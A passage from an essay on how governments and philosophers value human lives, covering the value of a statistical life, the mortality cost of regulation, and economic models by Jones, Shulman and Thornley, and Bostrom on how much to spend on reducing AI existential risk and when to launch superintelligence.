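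A more serious problem is that people are no longer quite equal. M + 5 is greater than M, so the doctor's usefulness counts again, and Durham and Pruss accept that the arguments for infinite value in Bailey and Rasmussen fail with these numbers. They suggest instead that people's final values differ only by an infinitesimal fraction. In their view, Mother Teresa had more value than Stalin, but the difference is negligible compared with the value either had simply as a person. It follows that a larger group is always worth more than a smaller one, whoever belongs to it. However, if two policies each save one person, only that small difference can decide between them, and a government would have to prefer the doctor to the toddler, or a good person to a bad one. Anyone drawn to infinite value because it seemed to make everyone equal will probably not want this.

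### Whether lives may still be traded for lives

If two lives are worth no more than one, then a certain rescue is worth no more than a doubtful one. Let *v* be the value of a life and suppose that 2*v* = *v*. Halving both sides gives *v* = ½*v*. But ½*v* is the expected value of an even chance of saving one person, so tossing a coin for the worker's life would be as good as saving him. Hájek finds the same problem with salvation. He sees no way to describe a reward so great that nothing could add to it, but where a smaller chance of it is still worth less than a larger one.

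Ranking policies by expected value therefore requires counting two lives as worth more than one. The repaired versions do this, so although they forbid any exchange of lives for money, they require giving up one life to save two. B saves 8,000 expected lives and A saves one. Even if B required a test that was certain to kill the worker, it would still save a net 7,999 expected lives and rank above A, because M appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

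A believer in infinite value may think that the government must not kill the worker, whatever the numbers are. She could put a third entry in front of the other two, for wrongful killings avoided, and then any policy that kills nobody would outrank B. But the ban would come entirely from the new entry, which is based on a view about what a government may do to a person, and it would hold even if lives had a modest finite value. The new entry would also rule out a policy that was certain to save 8 billion people if there were even a one-in-a-billion chance that the policy involved a wrongful killing.

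### Driving to dinner

The simpler versions are also sensitive to small risks. Suppose a ten-mile drive to a restaurant has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone. One ten-millionth of M is still infinite, and the unit is made up of ordinary events such as dinner, so no number of dinners could justify the drive.

Staying at home also has dangers, so the driver would have to find the safest way to spend each evening. She could consider whether she liked music or company only if two options carried exactly the same risk of death, which would hardly ever happen. In practice, the second number in the pair would never affect her decisions or a regulator's, even if the estimates of risk were little better than guesses.

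People don't live as if each life had infinite value, but a defender of that view can reply that common behaviour isn't necessarily justified. Millions of people drove without seat belts for decades and were wrong to. Most drivers have never thought about the risk, and some who have may be selfish, since the pedestrian they might hit gains nothing from the trip.

This is a good answer to someone who argues only from what people do. But if a grandmother knows the exact risk to pedestrians and still drives to see her grandchildren, few of us would think on reflection that she had done wrong, or that she placed little value on a pedestrian's life. A theory that implies otherwise needs strong support. The main reasons for believing in infinite value were that no price is high enough for a person and that people are equal. The view of dignity as a status accounts for both without implying that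 she did wrong.

We could excuse the grandmother by ignoring very small risks, but a cut-off just above one in a million would also eliminate B. Whether to discount tiny chances is a problem even when values are finite.

### When saving lives costs lives

Even a government that cared only about survival could not reduce the risk of death to zero. Viscusi calculates in *Pricing Lives* that if the United States spent its whole national income on preventing its 128,000 accidental deaths a year, it would have $115 million for each death and nothing left for food. Well before that point, the spending would start to cause deaths, because the people paying for it would have less to spend on their own health.

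The Regulatory Review's *How Much of an Income Drop Will Take a Life?* (2018) gives an example in which a government taxes everyone $100 to buy each of them a doctor's appointment, which lowers their risk of an early death by 1 in 100,000. People would have spent $10 of that money on doctors anyway, so they lose a tenth of an appointment and gain nine-tenths overall. By the same arithmetic, if each appointment cost $1,000 in tax, people would give up $100 of their own medical spending, which is a whole appointment, and the programme would save nobody. At that price, the government would be paying $100 million for each death its appointments prevent, before subtracting the effect of the lost private care.

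That is close to what economists estimate for the United States. Broughel and Viscusi (2021), in *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures*, put the cost that induces one death at between $83.1 million and $133.8 million, with a midpoint of $108.5 million, for 2019. The method goes back to Viscusi (1994), in *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria*, and uses this formula:

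Cost that induces one death = value of a statistical life ÷ share of each extra dollar that people spend on health

The value of a statistical life is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. *Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2017) put it at $9.4 million and estimated that people spend 7.6 to 12.5 cents of each extra dollar on health, which implies one death for every $75.4 million to $123.2 million in regulatory costs. The reasoning is that if a rule costs the public $100 million, people will spend roughly $10 million less on health, and if they were buying health care sensibly, that $10 million would have prevented about one death.

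The official figures have risen since then. *Standard RIA Values 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the US health department's central value of a statistical life as $14.1 million. If we put that into the formula and keep the same spending shares, one death corresponds to between $113 million and $185 million.

An older method compares the death rates of richer and poorer people, and produces much lower figures. *Estimating Fatalities Induced by the Economic Costs of Regulations* (Keeney, 1997) found one death for every $5 million of cost if everyone paid an equal amount, or $11.5 million if people paid in proportion to income. Critics object that illness also makes people poor, and that education may explain both good health and high income. When one group of critics controlled for more variables in some of the international data, the effect of income fell to a tenth of its size and was no longer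 statistically significant. The dispute reached Congress in 1992, after the White House budget office held up a rule on workplace air quality because the cost of complying might cause more deaths than the rule prevented. Congress's auditors replied that nobody had established that lower income caused the deaths.

Broughel and Viscusi accept much of this criticism and prefer the formula because it doesn't rely on such comparisons. But the formula has its own weaknesses. Some medical spending achieves very little, so it may take a larger loss of income to cause a death than the formula implies. The formula also leaves out the safety people buy through better cars and housing, so the loss needed might instead be smaller. Studies of sudden changes in income have mixed results. One study of Swedish lottery players found that winners were less likely to die, a later one found no effect on adult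 deaths, and a study of American pensioners found higher death rates among those who received larger pensions. Broughel and Viscusi answer that many such studies follow adults for only a few years, while poverty may do most of its damage in childhood. Large costs probably do cause some deaths, but the estimated number could be wrong by a factor of ten.

This doesn't make safety rules self-defeating in general. Nine air pollution rules they examined cost on average between $200,000 and $24 million per life saved, well under the limit, although the estimates were so uncertain that some rules might have saved nobody.

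It does change the order of the three policies. Suppose that A costs $300 million and B costs $100 billion, and that the government returns the $1 billion from C to taxpayers. With one death for every $108.5 million, the expected lives saved are roughly:

A: 1 − 2.8 = −1.8

B: 8,000 − 922 = 7,078

C: 9.2

A now causes more deaths than it prevents, and C, which was supposed to save only money, would save more lives than A even if A were free. If the critics are right that modest losses of income kill nobody, a free A ranks above C again. So an official who puts lives first must decide how far to trust an estimate of money's effect on health before choosing between the worker and the billion dollars. She also has to ask who pays, because, according to one study that Broughel and Viscusi cite, the loss needed to cause a death is about twice as large among the richest fifth of Americans as among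 the poorest fifth.

Putting lives first can still lead to a different decision than putting a price on them. A safety rule that costs $50 million for each life it saves would cause about half a death for each one it prevented. An official who cared only about the number of lives would adopt the rule, but one who used the health department's value of $14.1 million per life would reject it.

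## How do governments value a smaller risk of death, and what does that imply for AI?

It matters a great deal how governments arrive at figures like the health department's $14.1 million. They don't do it by asking what a person is worth. They apply these figures to rules on cars, chemicals and medicines, and a few economists and philosophers have now applied them to AI.

### From $100 to $10 million

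Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from some hazard, and that each would pay $100, but no more, to be rid of it. The economics newsletter Platypus Economics uses this example. Together they would pay $10 million, and removing the hazard would prevent one death on average, because 100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1. The value of a statistical life (VSL) in this group is therefore $10 million. We get the same answer by dividing one person's payment by the cut in her risk:

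VSL = $100 ÷ 1/100,000 = $10,000,000

Nobody in the group has offered $10 million for anything, and most of them couldn't.

Economists write the same idea in terms of wellbeing, or utility. Let V be the value to someone of being alive, meaning all the wellbeing she can expect from the rest of her life. Let u′(c) be the marginal utility of consumption, which is the extra wellbeing she gets from one more dollar when she already spends c. If she pays m dollars to cut her risk of death by r, she gives up about m × u′(c) and gains r × V. The most she will pay is the sum that makes the two equal:

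m × u′(c) = r × V

VSL = m ÷ r = V ÷ u′(c)

Two people who enjoy life equally can therefore have very different VSLs. If one is poorer, a dollar matters more to her (u′(c) is larger), so she will pay less for the same reduction in risk.

To find real values, economists compare jobs. If two jobs on building sites are alike except that one kills an extra 1 in 10,000 workers a year and pays $1,000 more, the workers who take it are accepting $1,000 for that risk, which implies a VSL of $10 million. Economists also look at what people pay for bicycle helmets, smoke alarms and safer cars, or simply ask them in surveys. American agencies rely mainly on wages and European ones on surveys, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

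Both methods have weaknesses. Workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are, or may have no other offer, and people who mind danger least tend to take the dangerous jobs. In surveys, people often say they would pay about the same for a safety measure whether it would cut their risk by 1 in 10,000 or by 2 in 10,000, although the second should be worth about twice as much. There is at least plenty of evidence to compare. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) mentions a recent international review of 277 studies from 49 countries.

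Airbags show how a government uses the figure. Platypus Economics estimates that they cost American car buyers about $6 billion a year and prevent about 5,000 deaths, which comes to $1.2 million per death prevented. At $10 million per death, preventing those deaths is worth $50 billion, about eight times what the airbags cost. If airbags prevented only 500 deaths a year, they would cost $12 million per death prevented, slightly more than the benefit.

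### The official figures, and what changed in 2026

The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million. The table in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date, starts at $9.1 million for 2012, and the increase since then reflects higher prices and real incomes. Britain's transport ministry uses a much lower figure, roughly £2 million for each road death prevented, which goes back to a small survey in the 1990s.

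In its analysis of a rule on gas turbines, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing two pollutants, ozone and fine particles (soot), until it had enough confidence in its models. It said its earlier estimates had given the public a false sense of precision. It would still estimate how many tons of pollution a rule prevented. In January 2026 several news outlets overstated the change, reporting that the Trump administration had reduced the value of a human life to zero. The agency had been using a value of about $11.7 million, according to Lubin, in *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life*.

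Hubbell and Krupnick, one of whom led the team that built the agency's software for estimating these benefits, reply that the agency had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that successive panels of outside scientists had approved its methods. They also point out that the agency did not hold its cost estimates to the same standard. The turbine analysis puts the cost of the stricter limits in 2027 at $1.01 million and includes little about how far off that figure could be.

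The change has less legal effect than the outcry implied. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that Congress told the agency to set air pollution standards without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of people's health. Presidents, beginning with Carter and Reagan, added the cost-benefit analyses by executive order. But the analyses still influence what an administration chooses to do and how it defends the choice. Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, said in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore when the costs have one. That seems right, because readers who see a total for costs and a blank for benefits tend to treat the blank as zero.

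The agency's spokeswoman defended the change by saying that "dollars and cents don't define" the worth of clean air or safe water, a claim Kant could have accepted. But in this case, refusing to name a price made it easier to relax a limit on pollution, so people who dislike pricing lives can't assume that dropping the price protects anyone.

In a second change, in February, the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew guidance from 2024 that had counted a child's death as twice as great a loss as an adult's. CPSC (2026) explains that the agency was returning to a method consistent with other agencies' and objects that the withdrawn guidance appeared to inflate benefits. The Department of Transportation only updated its figure, so the VSL remains in ordinary use in the United States.

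The environmental agency's argument, applied to AI, would prevent regulators from ever putting a dollar value on reducing catastrophic risk. The link between soot and early death rests on decades of health studies, while estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe rest mostly on judgement. If the soot estimates are too uncertain to put in dollars, the AI estimates are too, and every AI safety rule would appear in a regulator's analysis as a pure cost.

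### Objections to the figure

The most common complaint about the VSL is that it puts a price on people. Hubbell and Krupnick answer that the VSL is "emphatically not the value of a human life". If someone pays $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, it doesn't follow that she would let you kill her for $10 million. This is a good reply to the charge that officials are selling lives, and it fits the view that a person has dignity and no price. But the figure can still do harm, because a government that uses $14 million instead of $20 million will reject some rules that the higher figure would justify, and more people will die.

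A better objection is that the VSL rises with income. The economist Chevalier notes that income per head and estimates of the VSL in Europe are both about half the American level, which might suggest that a European's death matters half as much. Economists reply that using the lower figure respects what people with less money want. If a poor country used the American figure to decide how much to spend on crash barriers, it would take money from people who would rather spend it on food or a clinic.

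That reply works when the people protected are also the people paying, but it is much weaker for frontier AI. If a company in California exposes a Kenyan farmer to a risk, the company, not the farmer, would pay for a safety rule. His low VSL then shows only that he could not afford to pay the company to stop, which is no reason to protect him less. Within one country, governments largely avoid this problem by using the same figure for rich and poor citizens.

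The philosopher John Broome raised a deeper objection in *Trying to Value a Life* (1978). Suppose a government knows that a building project will kill one of 100,000 residents, but not which one. If each resident would accept $100 for bearing the risk, $10 million is enough to compensate them all, and the project should go ahead if it is worth more than that. Now suppose the government learns that the victim will be Mrs Green. No sum would compensate her for certain death, so the project now fails the test, even though only the government's knowledge has changed. Broome thought it wrong for a decision about someone's death to depend on not knowing who would die.

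Defenders of the VSL answer that the residents don't know who will die either, and that they make this kind of choice all the time. Mrs Green drives to work, and if you had asked her beforehand, she might have wanted the project. Defenders of the VSL judge a policy ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, while their opponents judge it ex post, by how people end up. The ex ante view is more convincing where people chose the risk, or would have, than where someone else chose it for them.

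Broome's objection is strongest for hazards that will almost certainly kill somebody, such as air pollution or an unsafe medical chatbot with millions of users. Human extinction would kill everybody, so a 1 per cent chance of it leaves a 99 per cent chance that nobody dies from it. In neither case does some unidentified person bear the loss so that others can gain. The VSL may therefore be easier to defend for extinction than for the deaths it usually covers, at least on this point.

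The value of a statistical life (VSL) is estimated from small risks, and we cannot simply scale it up to large ones. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death will probably pay about $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk. At the same rate, she would pay $1 million to avoid a 1 in 10 risk, but she doesn't have $1 million. As she spends more on safety, she also has less left for everything else, so each remaining dollar matters more to her, u′(c) rises, and V ÷ u′(c) falls. By contrast, the sum she would demand to *accept* a risk grows faster than the risk, and there may be no sum she would take in exchange for certain death.

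This limits what we can infer about very dangerous AI, but it does not rule out using the VSL, because the relevant figure is how much a policy changes each person's risk. A measure that lowers someone's chance of dying in a catastrophe from 5 per cent to 4.99 per cent changes it by 1 in 10,000, about the size of risk the wage studies measure.

### Jones on AI and one per cent of GDP

The Stanford economist Charles Jones made the best-known attempt to apply these figures to AI. His paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) starts from a value of $10 million per life. For an average American, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is then worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Since the $100,000 protects decades of remaining life, people could spread the payment over the years before then. If the danger arrives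 within 10 to 20 years, they would pay 5 to 10 per cent of their income a year.

This is the value of removing the risk completely. How much to spend depends on how much of the risk the spending would remove.

To show that such sums are not absurd, Jones compares them with the economic losses of the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States lost about 4 per cent of GDP as people and governments cut back economic activity in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 per cent of the population. Many AI experts put the chance of catastrophe higher than 0.3 per cent. Jones admits that the comparison has limits, since the pandemic was short and nobody thinks 4 per cent was exactly the right amount. A further problem is that people who stayed at home in 2020 were mostly protecting themselves and their families, and they could see the hospitals filling up. Their behaviour is weak evidence of what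 they would pay in tax towards preventing an event that may never happen.

Jones then builds a model. A typical person has an income y, which she divides between consumption c and spending on safety x. At the end of a period of about ten years, either AI causes human extinction or the danger passes. She chooses x to maximise:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is her wellbeing during the dangerous period, V is the value of her life afterwards, β discounts V because it lies in the future, and δ(x) is the chance of extinction, which falls as she spends more:

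δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

If she spends nothing, the risk is δ₀. However much she spends, it never falls below (1 − φ)δ₀, so φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove, and α determines how quickly spending removes it. Nobody has measured any of these parameters, so Jones picks plausible values. In his main case, δ₀ is 1 per cent, spending can remove half of that, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He values the rest of her life at 180 times a year's consumption, or $10 million, and gives no weight to future generations.

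With these values, optimal spending in the model is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk is half as large, optimal spending falls to 8.3 per cent of GDP.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain values at random from wide ranges (for example, an extinction risk of up to 2 per cent and a value of life between $5 million and $15 million). The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent. When he gave some weight to one future generation as large as the present one, the average rose to 18.4 per cent, and the share of runs in which the best level was zero fell to 15 per cent. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers,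 even for people who care only about themselves.

Spending nothing is best when the first dollar of safety is worth less than the consumption it replaces. Jones gives a simple approximate test. Let W be the value of removing all the risk that money can remove, measured in years of income, let ξ be the share of that risk which a year's GDP would eliminate, and let T be the number of years before the danger arrives. Then nobody should spend anything if:

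ξ × T × W < 1

In the main case, Jones values the remaining life at about 120 years of income after allowing for ageing and discounting, so W is 0.5% × 120 = 0.6. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. It would fall below 1 if spending were only a fifth as effective at reducing the risk, or if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

### A problem with the units

The spending recommended in the March 2025 version of the paper seems inconsistent with the value of life the paper uses. Spending 15.8 per cent of income for ten years costs a person 1.58 years' income and lowers her risk of death by a third of a percentage point. If her life is worth 180 years' income, that reduction is worth about 0.6 years' income. The recommended spending is therefore more than twice what the added safety is worth to her.

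The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in multiples of one year's income, which makes life look ten times too valuable relative to the cost. If we put both in ten-year units, W falls from 0.6 to 0.06 and the product in the test falls from 3 to 0.3, so spending nothing becomes best in his main case.

The $100,000 figure does not depend on the model. We can also test the 1 per cent figure without the model. One per cent of GDP a year for ten years costs each American about $8,500. At $10 million per life, that is worth paying if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least $8,500 ÷ $10 million, or a little under a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 per cent would need to believe that roughly $290 billion a year could remove about a twelfth of it. That isn't far-fetched, but Jones's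 main case assumes the same money would remove only about a thirtieth.

So the case for spending 1 per cent of GDP depends almost entirely on how much safety the money would buy, and there is very little evidence on that. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) asked how much risk each dollar was supposed to remove. The commenter also feared that a sudden $100 billion a year might do more harm than good, because people who work on AI risk already accuse one another of making it worse. Jones's formula does not allow for spending that increases risk, since δ(x) can only fall as spending rises. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

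Platypus Economics reported in September 2026 that Jones was on leave from Stanford and working at Anthropic. The newsletter said that before moving he wrote this paper and an earlier one on how much extinction risk to accept in exchange for growth. In any case, acting on his conclusion would cost AI companies money if governments taxed them to fund it, and he raises the idea of a tax on AI chips.

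### Leaving future generations out

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the kind governments already use for roads, is enough to justify doing far more about catastrophes. Some philosophers instead argue for reducing existential risk because extinction would prevent the existence of an enormous number of future people. Shulman and Thornley think this argument would also justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people alive today for minute reductions in risk, which voters would never accept.

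They consider a ten-year programme to reduce the risks of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. It includes prototype vaccines, a system to monitor waste water for new diseases, arms control, and research on AI safety, and they put the total cost at less than $400 billion. A global catastrophe, by their definition, kills at least 5 billion people. They assume that the programme would lower the chance of one during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since the world will have fewer than 9 billion people, each American's risk of death falls by at least 5/9 of that, or 0.055 points. The rest is multiplication:

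Expected American lives saved = 0.00055 × 330 million = 181,500

Value = 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

Value after discounting = $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The $7 million is the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation used for 2021. The last line discounts the benefits by 7 per cent a year for ten years, which treats all the costs as coming at the start and all the safety benefits at the end. Even then, the benefits are more than one and a half times the cost. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefits would exceed the cost even if only those people were counted. If the programme lowered the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which the authors think more likely, the benefits would be over five times the cost.

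Their calculation also avoids the problem of large risks. A change of 0.055 percentage points over a decade is about 1 in 18,000 a year, well within the range where people's choices about jobs and smoke alarms can be used to estimate how much they value a smaller risk of death.

The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the programme would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The paper claims that, across a huge number of imagined worlds like ours, each compatible with what we know, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This restates the estimate without adding evidence for it. The estimate is also far more optimistic than Jones's. Each billion dollars spent on the programme lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 400,000, while in Jones's main case the first billion lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 8 million. The two estimates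 aren't quite comparable, since pandemics and nuclear wars are easier to prepare for than a hostile AI, but a twentyfold difference is enough to determine whether a programme is worth its cost.

Most of the $400 billion would go on pandemics, and at most $10 billion on AI. By the paper's method, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it had a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. That threshold is much easier to meet than the one for spending 1 per cent of GDP, and a sceptic who thinks AI catastrophe very unlikely could still accept that the spending meets it. However, it is unclear whether anyone can tell a 1 in 65,000 chance from a 1 in 10 million chance, which is part of the wider doubt about such probabilities.

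### Who would pay

Jones writes as if one person were deciding for everybody. In *Existential AI risk*, a published discussion of Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest much more, but asks which governments would do it. A country that buys vaccines can give them to its own citizens first, but if it pays to make extinction less likely, it protects everyone, including people in countries that paid nothing.

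Chevalier compares AI with asteroids, another danger that crosses borders. The United States has spent, by a generous estimate, $3 billion on finding asteroids and learning to deflect them. In 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the path of a harmless one. Chevalier guesses that this work has halved the chance of an impact that would devastate the country, which lowers each American's risk of death by about 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. In a population of 340 million, that saves about 4,000 expected lives, at roughly $0.75 million each. If a life is worth $7.5 million, the sum Jones uses for someone ten years from now, the country should have been willing to spend far more. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and the rest of the world spends almost nothing.

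In a 2023 survey, only 9 per cent of Americans thought NASA should leave asteroids alone. Chevalier suggests that people may find it hard to judge whether a government is spending enough on a very unlikely event. This would be harder still for AI, because experts disagree about the probability. Alternatively, people may think extinction is less bad than the sum of everyone's individual deaths, in which case multiplying the VSL by the population is a mistake. Her figures don't show which explanation is right, and low spending is weak evidence about what people value, since governments neglect many things their citizens want.

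AI also differs from asteroids because countries can make money by taking the risk. If the United States limits its own AI companies, another country might see a chance to overtake them and take more risk than before, which would undo some of the benefit. Chevalier thinks this is most likely in countries where people need the income most.

Shulman and Thornley see the same facts as an opportunity for countries to share costs. Suppose a measure would cost $1 trillion and lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. By their cautious estimates, it would be worth only $646 billion to Americans, so the United States should not fund it alone, but a group of countries would all gain by splitting the cost. Their arithmetic is right, but each country would gain even more if the others paid, and climate negotiations suggest that this makes cost-sharing hard to arrange.

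### At $50,000 a life

The legal scholar and judge Richard Posner used a much lower figure in *Catastrophe* (2004), his book on disasters that could end civilisation. He valued each life at $50,000, partly because he doubted that what people pay to avoid everyday risks tells us much about very remote ones. At least one report on catastrophic risk was still using his figure in 2025. It is 200 times smaller than $10 million, and the effect on policy is drastic:

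| | At $10 million per life | At $50,000 per life |
|---|---|---|
| Value to one American of avoiding a 1% risk | $100,000 | $500 |
| Value to 340 million Americans | $34 trillion | $170 billion |
| Value of the 181,500 lives in Shulman and Thornley's example, before discounting | $1.8 trillion | $9 billion |

The $400 billion programme passes in one column and fails in the other, both by a wide margin. Posner's doubt is reasonable for a one in a billion event, such as the physics accident he discusses in the book. It is a poor reason to value a life at $50,000 for AI if the risk is anywhere near 1 per cent, because that is larger than the risks in the wage studies. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is tiny should use a low probability but not a lower value of life as well, because that would count the same doubt twice.

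Smaller disagreements about value can also change the result. Health economists often value a year of life in good health instead of a whole life, and American researchers have long cited $50,000 as the most a treatment should cost for each such year gained. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the catastrophe programme is worth $412 billion at $100,000 a year, so it only just passes. At $50,000 it would be worth half that and fail, although they believe many of its separate parts would still pass. They think $50,000 is out of date, since nobody has adjusted it for inflation or growth since the mid-1990s.

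### A life for $5,000

Distributing mosquito nets and malaria medicine in poor countries is a cheaper way to save lives than any of these. GiveWell, an organisation that compares charities, estimates that charities doing this work can prevent a death for about $5,000. The millions of dollars spent per life on AI could instead save hundreds of children.

The $400 billion programme would protect foreigners as well as Americans, so its cost per life saved should count lives worldwide. Cutting the chance that 5 billion people die by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives on average, at $80,000 each. If the cut is 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000. Both figures are far below the American VSL, but the nets are still between 3 and 16 times cheaper. The AI part of the programme costs $10 billion, which would prevent 2 million deaths if spent on nets at $5,000 per death prevented. To match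 that, the AI spending would need a 1 in 2,500 chance of preventing a catastrophe, compared with the 1 in 65,000 that was enough to satisfy an American cost-benefit analysis.

The evidence for the nets is also better. Researchers have tested them in randomised trials and counted the children who survived, which no one can do for an AI catastrophe that didn't happen.

However, the cost of preventing a death would not stay at $5,000 for long. At that rate, $400 billion would prevent 80 million deaths, but malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. The charities would reach everyone they could help cheaply well before the money ran out, and preventing further deaths would then cost much more. The comparison is therefore a strong reason to fund the nets fully, but a weaker reason to spend nothing on AI afterwards.

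The argument also implies more than its supporters usually want. Airbags cost 240 times as much per life saved as mosquito nets, but few people think the United States should remove them and send the savings to Africa. Most of us accept that a government may spend taxes on protecting its own citizens, even when the money would save more lives elsewhere. If that justifies airbags, it also justifies spending on AI safety. And a government that cancels an AI safety programme is unlikely to spend the money on malaria, so children at risk of the disease would probably gain nothing.

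A private donor is in a different position, because she can choose between the nets and the AI work. So is anyone who defends spending on AI by saying that every life counts equally, wherever the person lives. On that principle, the nets come first unless the donor believes that the AI work has at least that 1 in 2,500 chance for each $10 billion, or she gives weight to people not yet born.

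## Would slowing AI cost more lives than it saves?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI could cure whatever is killing them, a government that delayed it for a year would be letting those 62 million people die. This is what Andreessen means when he says that slowing AI will cost lives. But a delay can also save lives by making human extinction less likely. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million people in expectation, so by this crude count a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the chance by at least about 0.8 of a percentage point. The count overstates the deaths a delay would cause, because it assumes that everyone stops dying on the day AI is released.

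The philosopher Nick Bostrom works out the argument in much more detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). His 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to take the danger of extinction from AI seriously, and he still thinks the danger is real. In the new paper, he asks when launching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would be best for people alive now. This is a person-affecting view, and he leaves future generations for later work.

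Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that if nobody builds it, everyone dies too, mostly of disease and old age. He therefore compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether and when to have a dangerous operation, rather than to someone playing Russian roulette.

### From 40 years to 1,400

Let L₀ be the number of years an average person has left without superintelligence, L₁ the number with it, and x the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching now gives each person (1 − x) × L₁ years in expectation, and never launching gives L₀. Launching raises life expectancy if:

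(1 − x) × L₁ > L₀

x < 1 − L₀/L₁

World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom sets L₀ at 40. For L₁, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in a given year is about 0.07%. Someone who faced that risk every year would live about 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 0.97

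When readers objected to this figure, he replied that the model does not show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. It shows only that, on the given assumptions, life expectancy would be higher below that level. It leaves out how the gains are distributed and that each extra year may be worth less than the last. The paper also denies that its analysis supports any particular policy. However, its abstract claims that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", so readers had some reason to take it as advice.

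The 97 per cent comes from comparing a launch now with no launch ever. Most people who want to slow AI down, including Amodei and Lifland, want a later launch, and the paper's other models are about that choice.

### How long to wait

In the next model people die at a constant rate of m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5% a year, until the launch, and at m₁ = 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. Meanwhile safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year. If r is the rate of that reduction (as a continuous rate), the best time to launch is when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to:

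p* = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Each year of delay makes launching AI safer, but one person in forty dies during that year. As the danger shrinks, each further year of research reduces it by less, and eventually the deaths during another year of waiting outweigh the gain in safety.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe starts at 50 per cent and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Then r is 0.105, and under the model the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk reaches p*, 19 per cent. If research halves the risk each year, the best wait is 3.9 years, by which time the risk is 3 per cent. If research cuts the risk by only 1 per cent a year, it is best to launch immediately, at 50 per cent, because waiting achieves too little. Long waits are best when the risk starts very high and falls slowly but steadily.

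Bostrom then considers discounting, which means caring less about later years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a life with a yearly death rate of m is worth 1 ÷ (m + 0.03) years, so 40 years shrink to 18 and 1,400 to 33. An enormous gain becomes less than a doubling, which favours a later launch. An earlier launch looks better if life after a successful one would be twice as good as life now. This effect is limited because a better future also makes it more important to survive to enjoy it. With the same discounting and safety improving by a tenth a year, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching at once if the risk were above 34 per cent.

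Finally, an extra decade may be worth less to someone who already expects to live for centuries than to someone with thirty years left. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, although the simplest model treats that as a fair bet. Accounting for this favours waiting longer. The table adds one consideration at a time. The percentages follow from the formulas in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the waits come from its tables.

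| What the model counts | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 9.4 years |
| Also a 3% discount rate | 44% | 11.3 years |
| Also a life twice as good afterwards | 72% | 6.7 years |
| Also a diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 8.4 years |

Giving slightly less weight to later years cuts the famous number by more than half, but it changes the recommended wait much less. The wait depends more on how fast safety research reduces the danger than on anything in the left-hand column, and nobody has measured that rate.

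### The old, the sick and the poor

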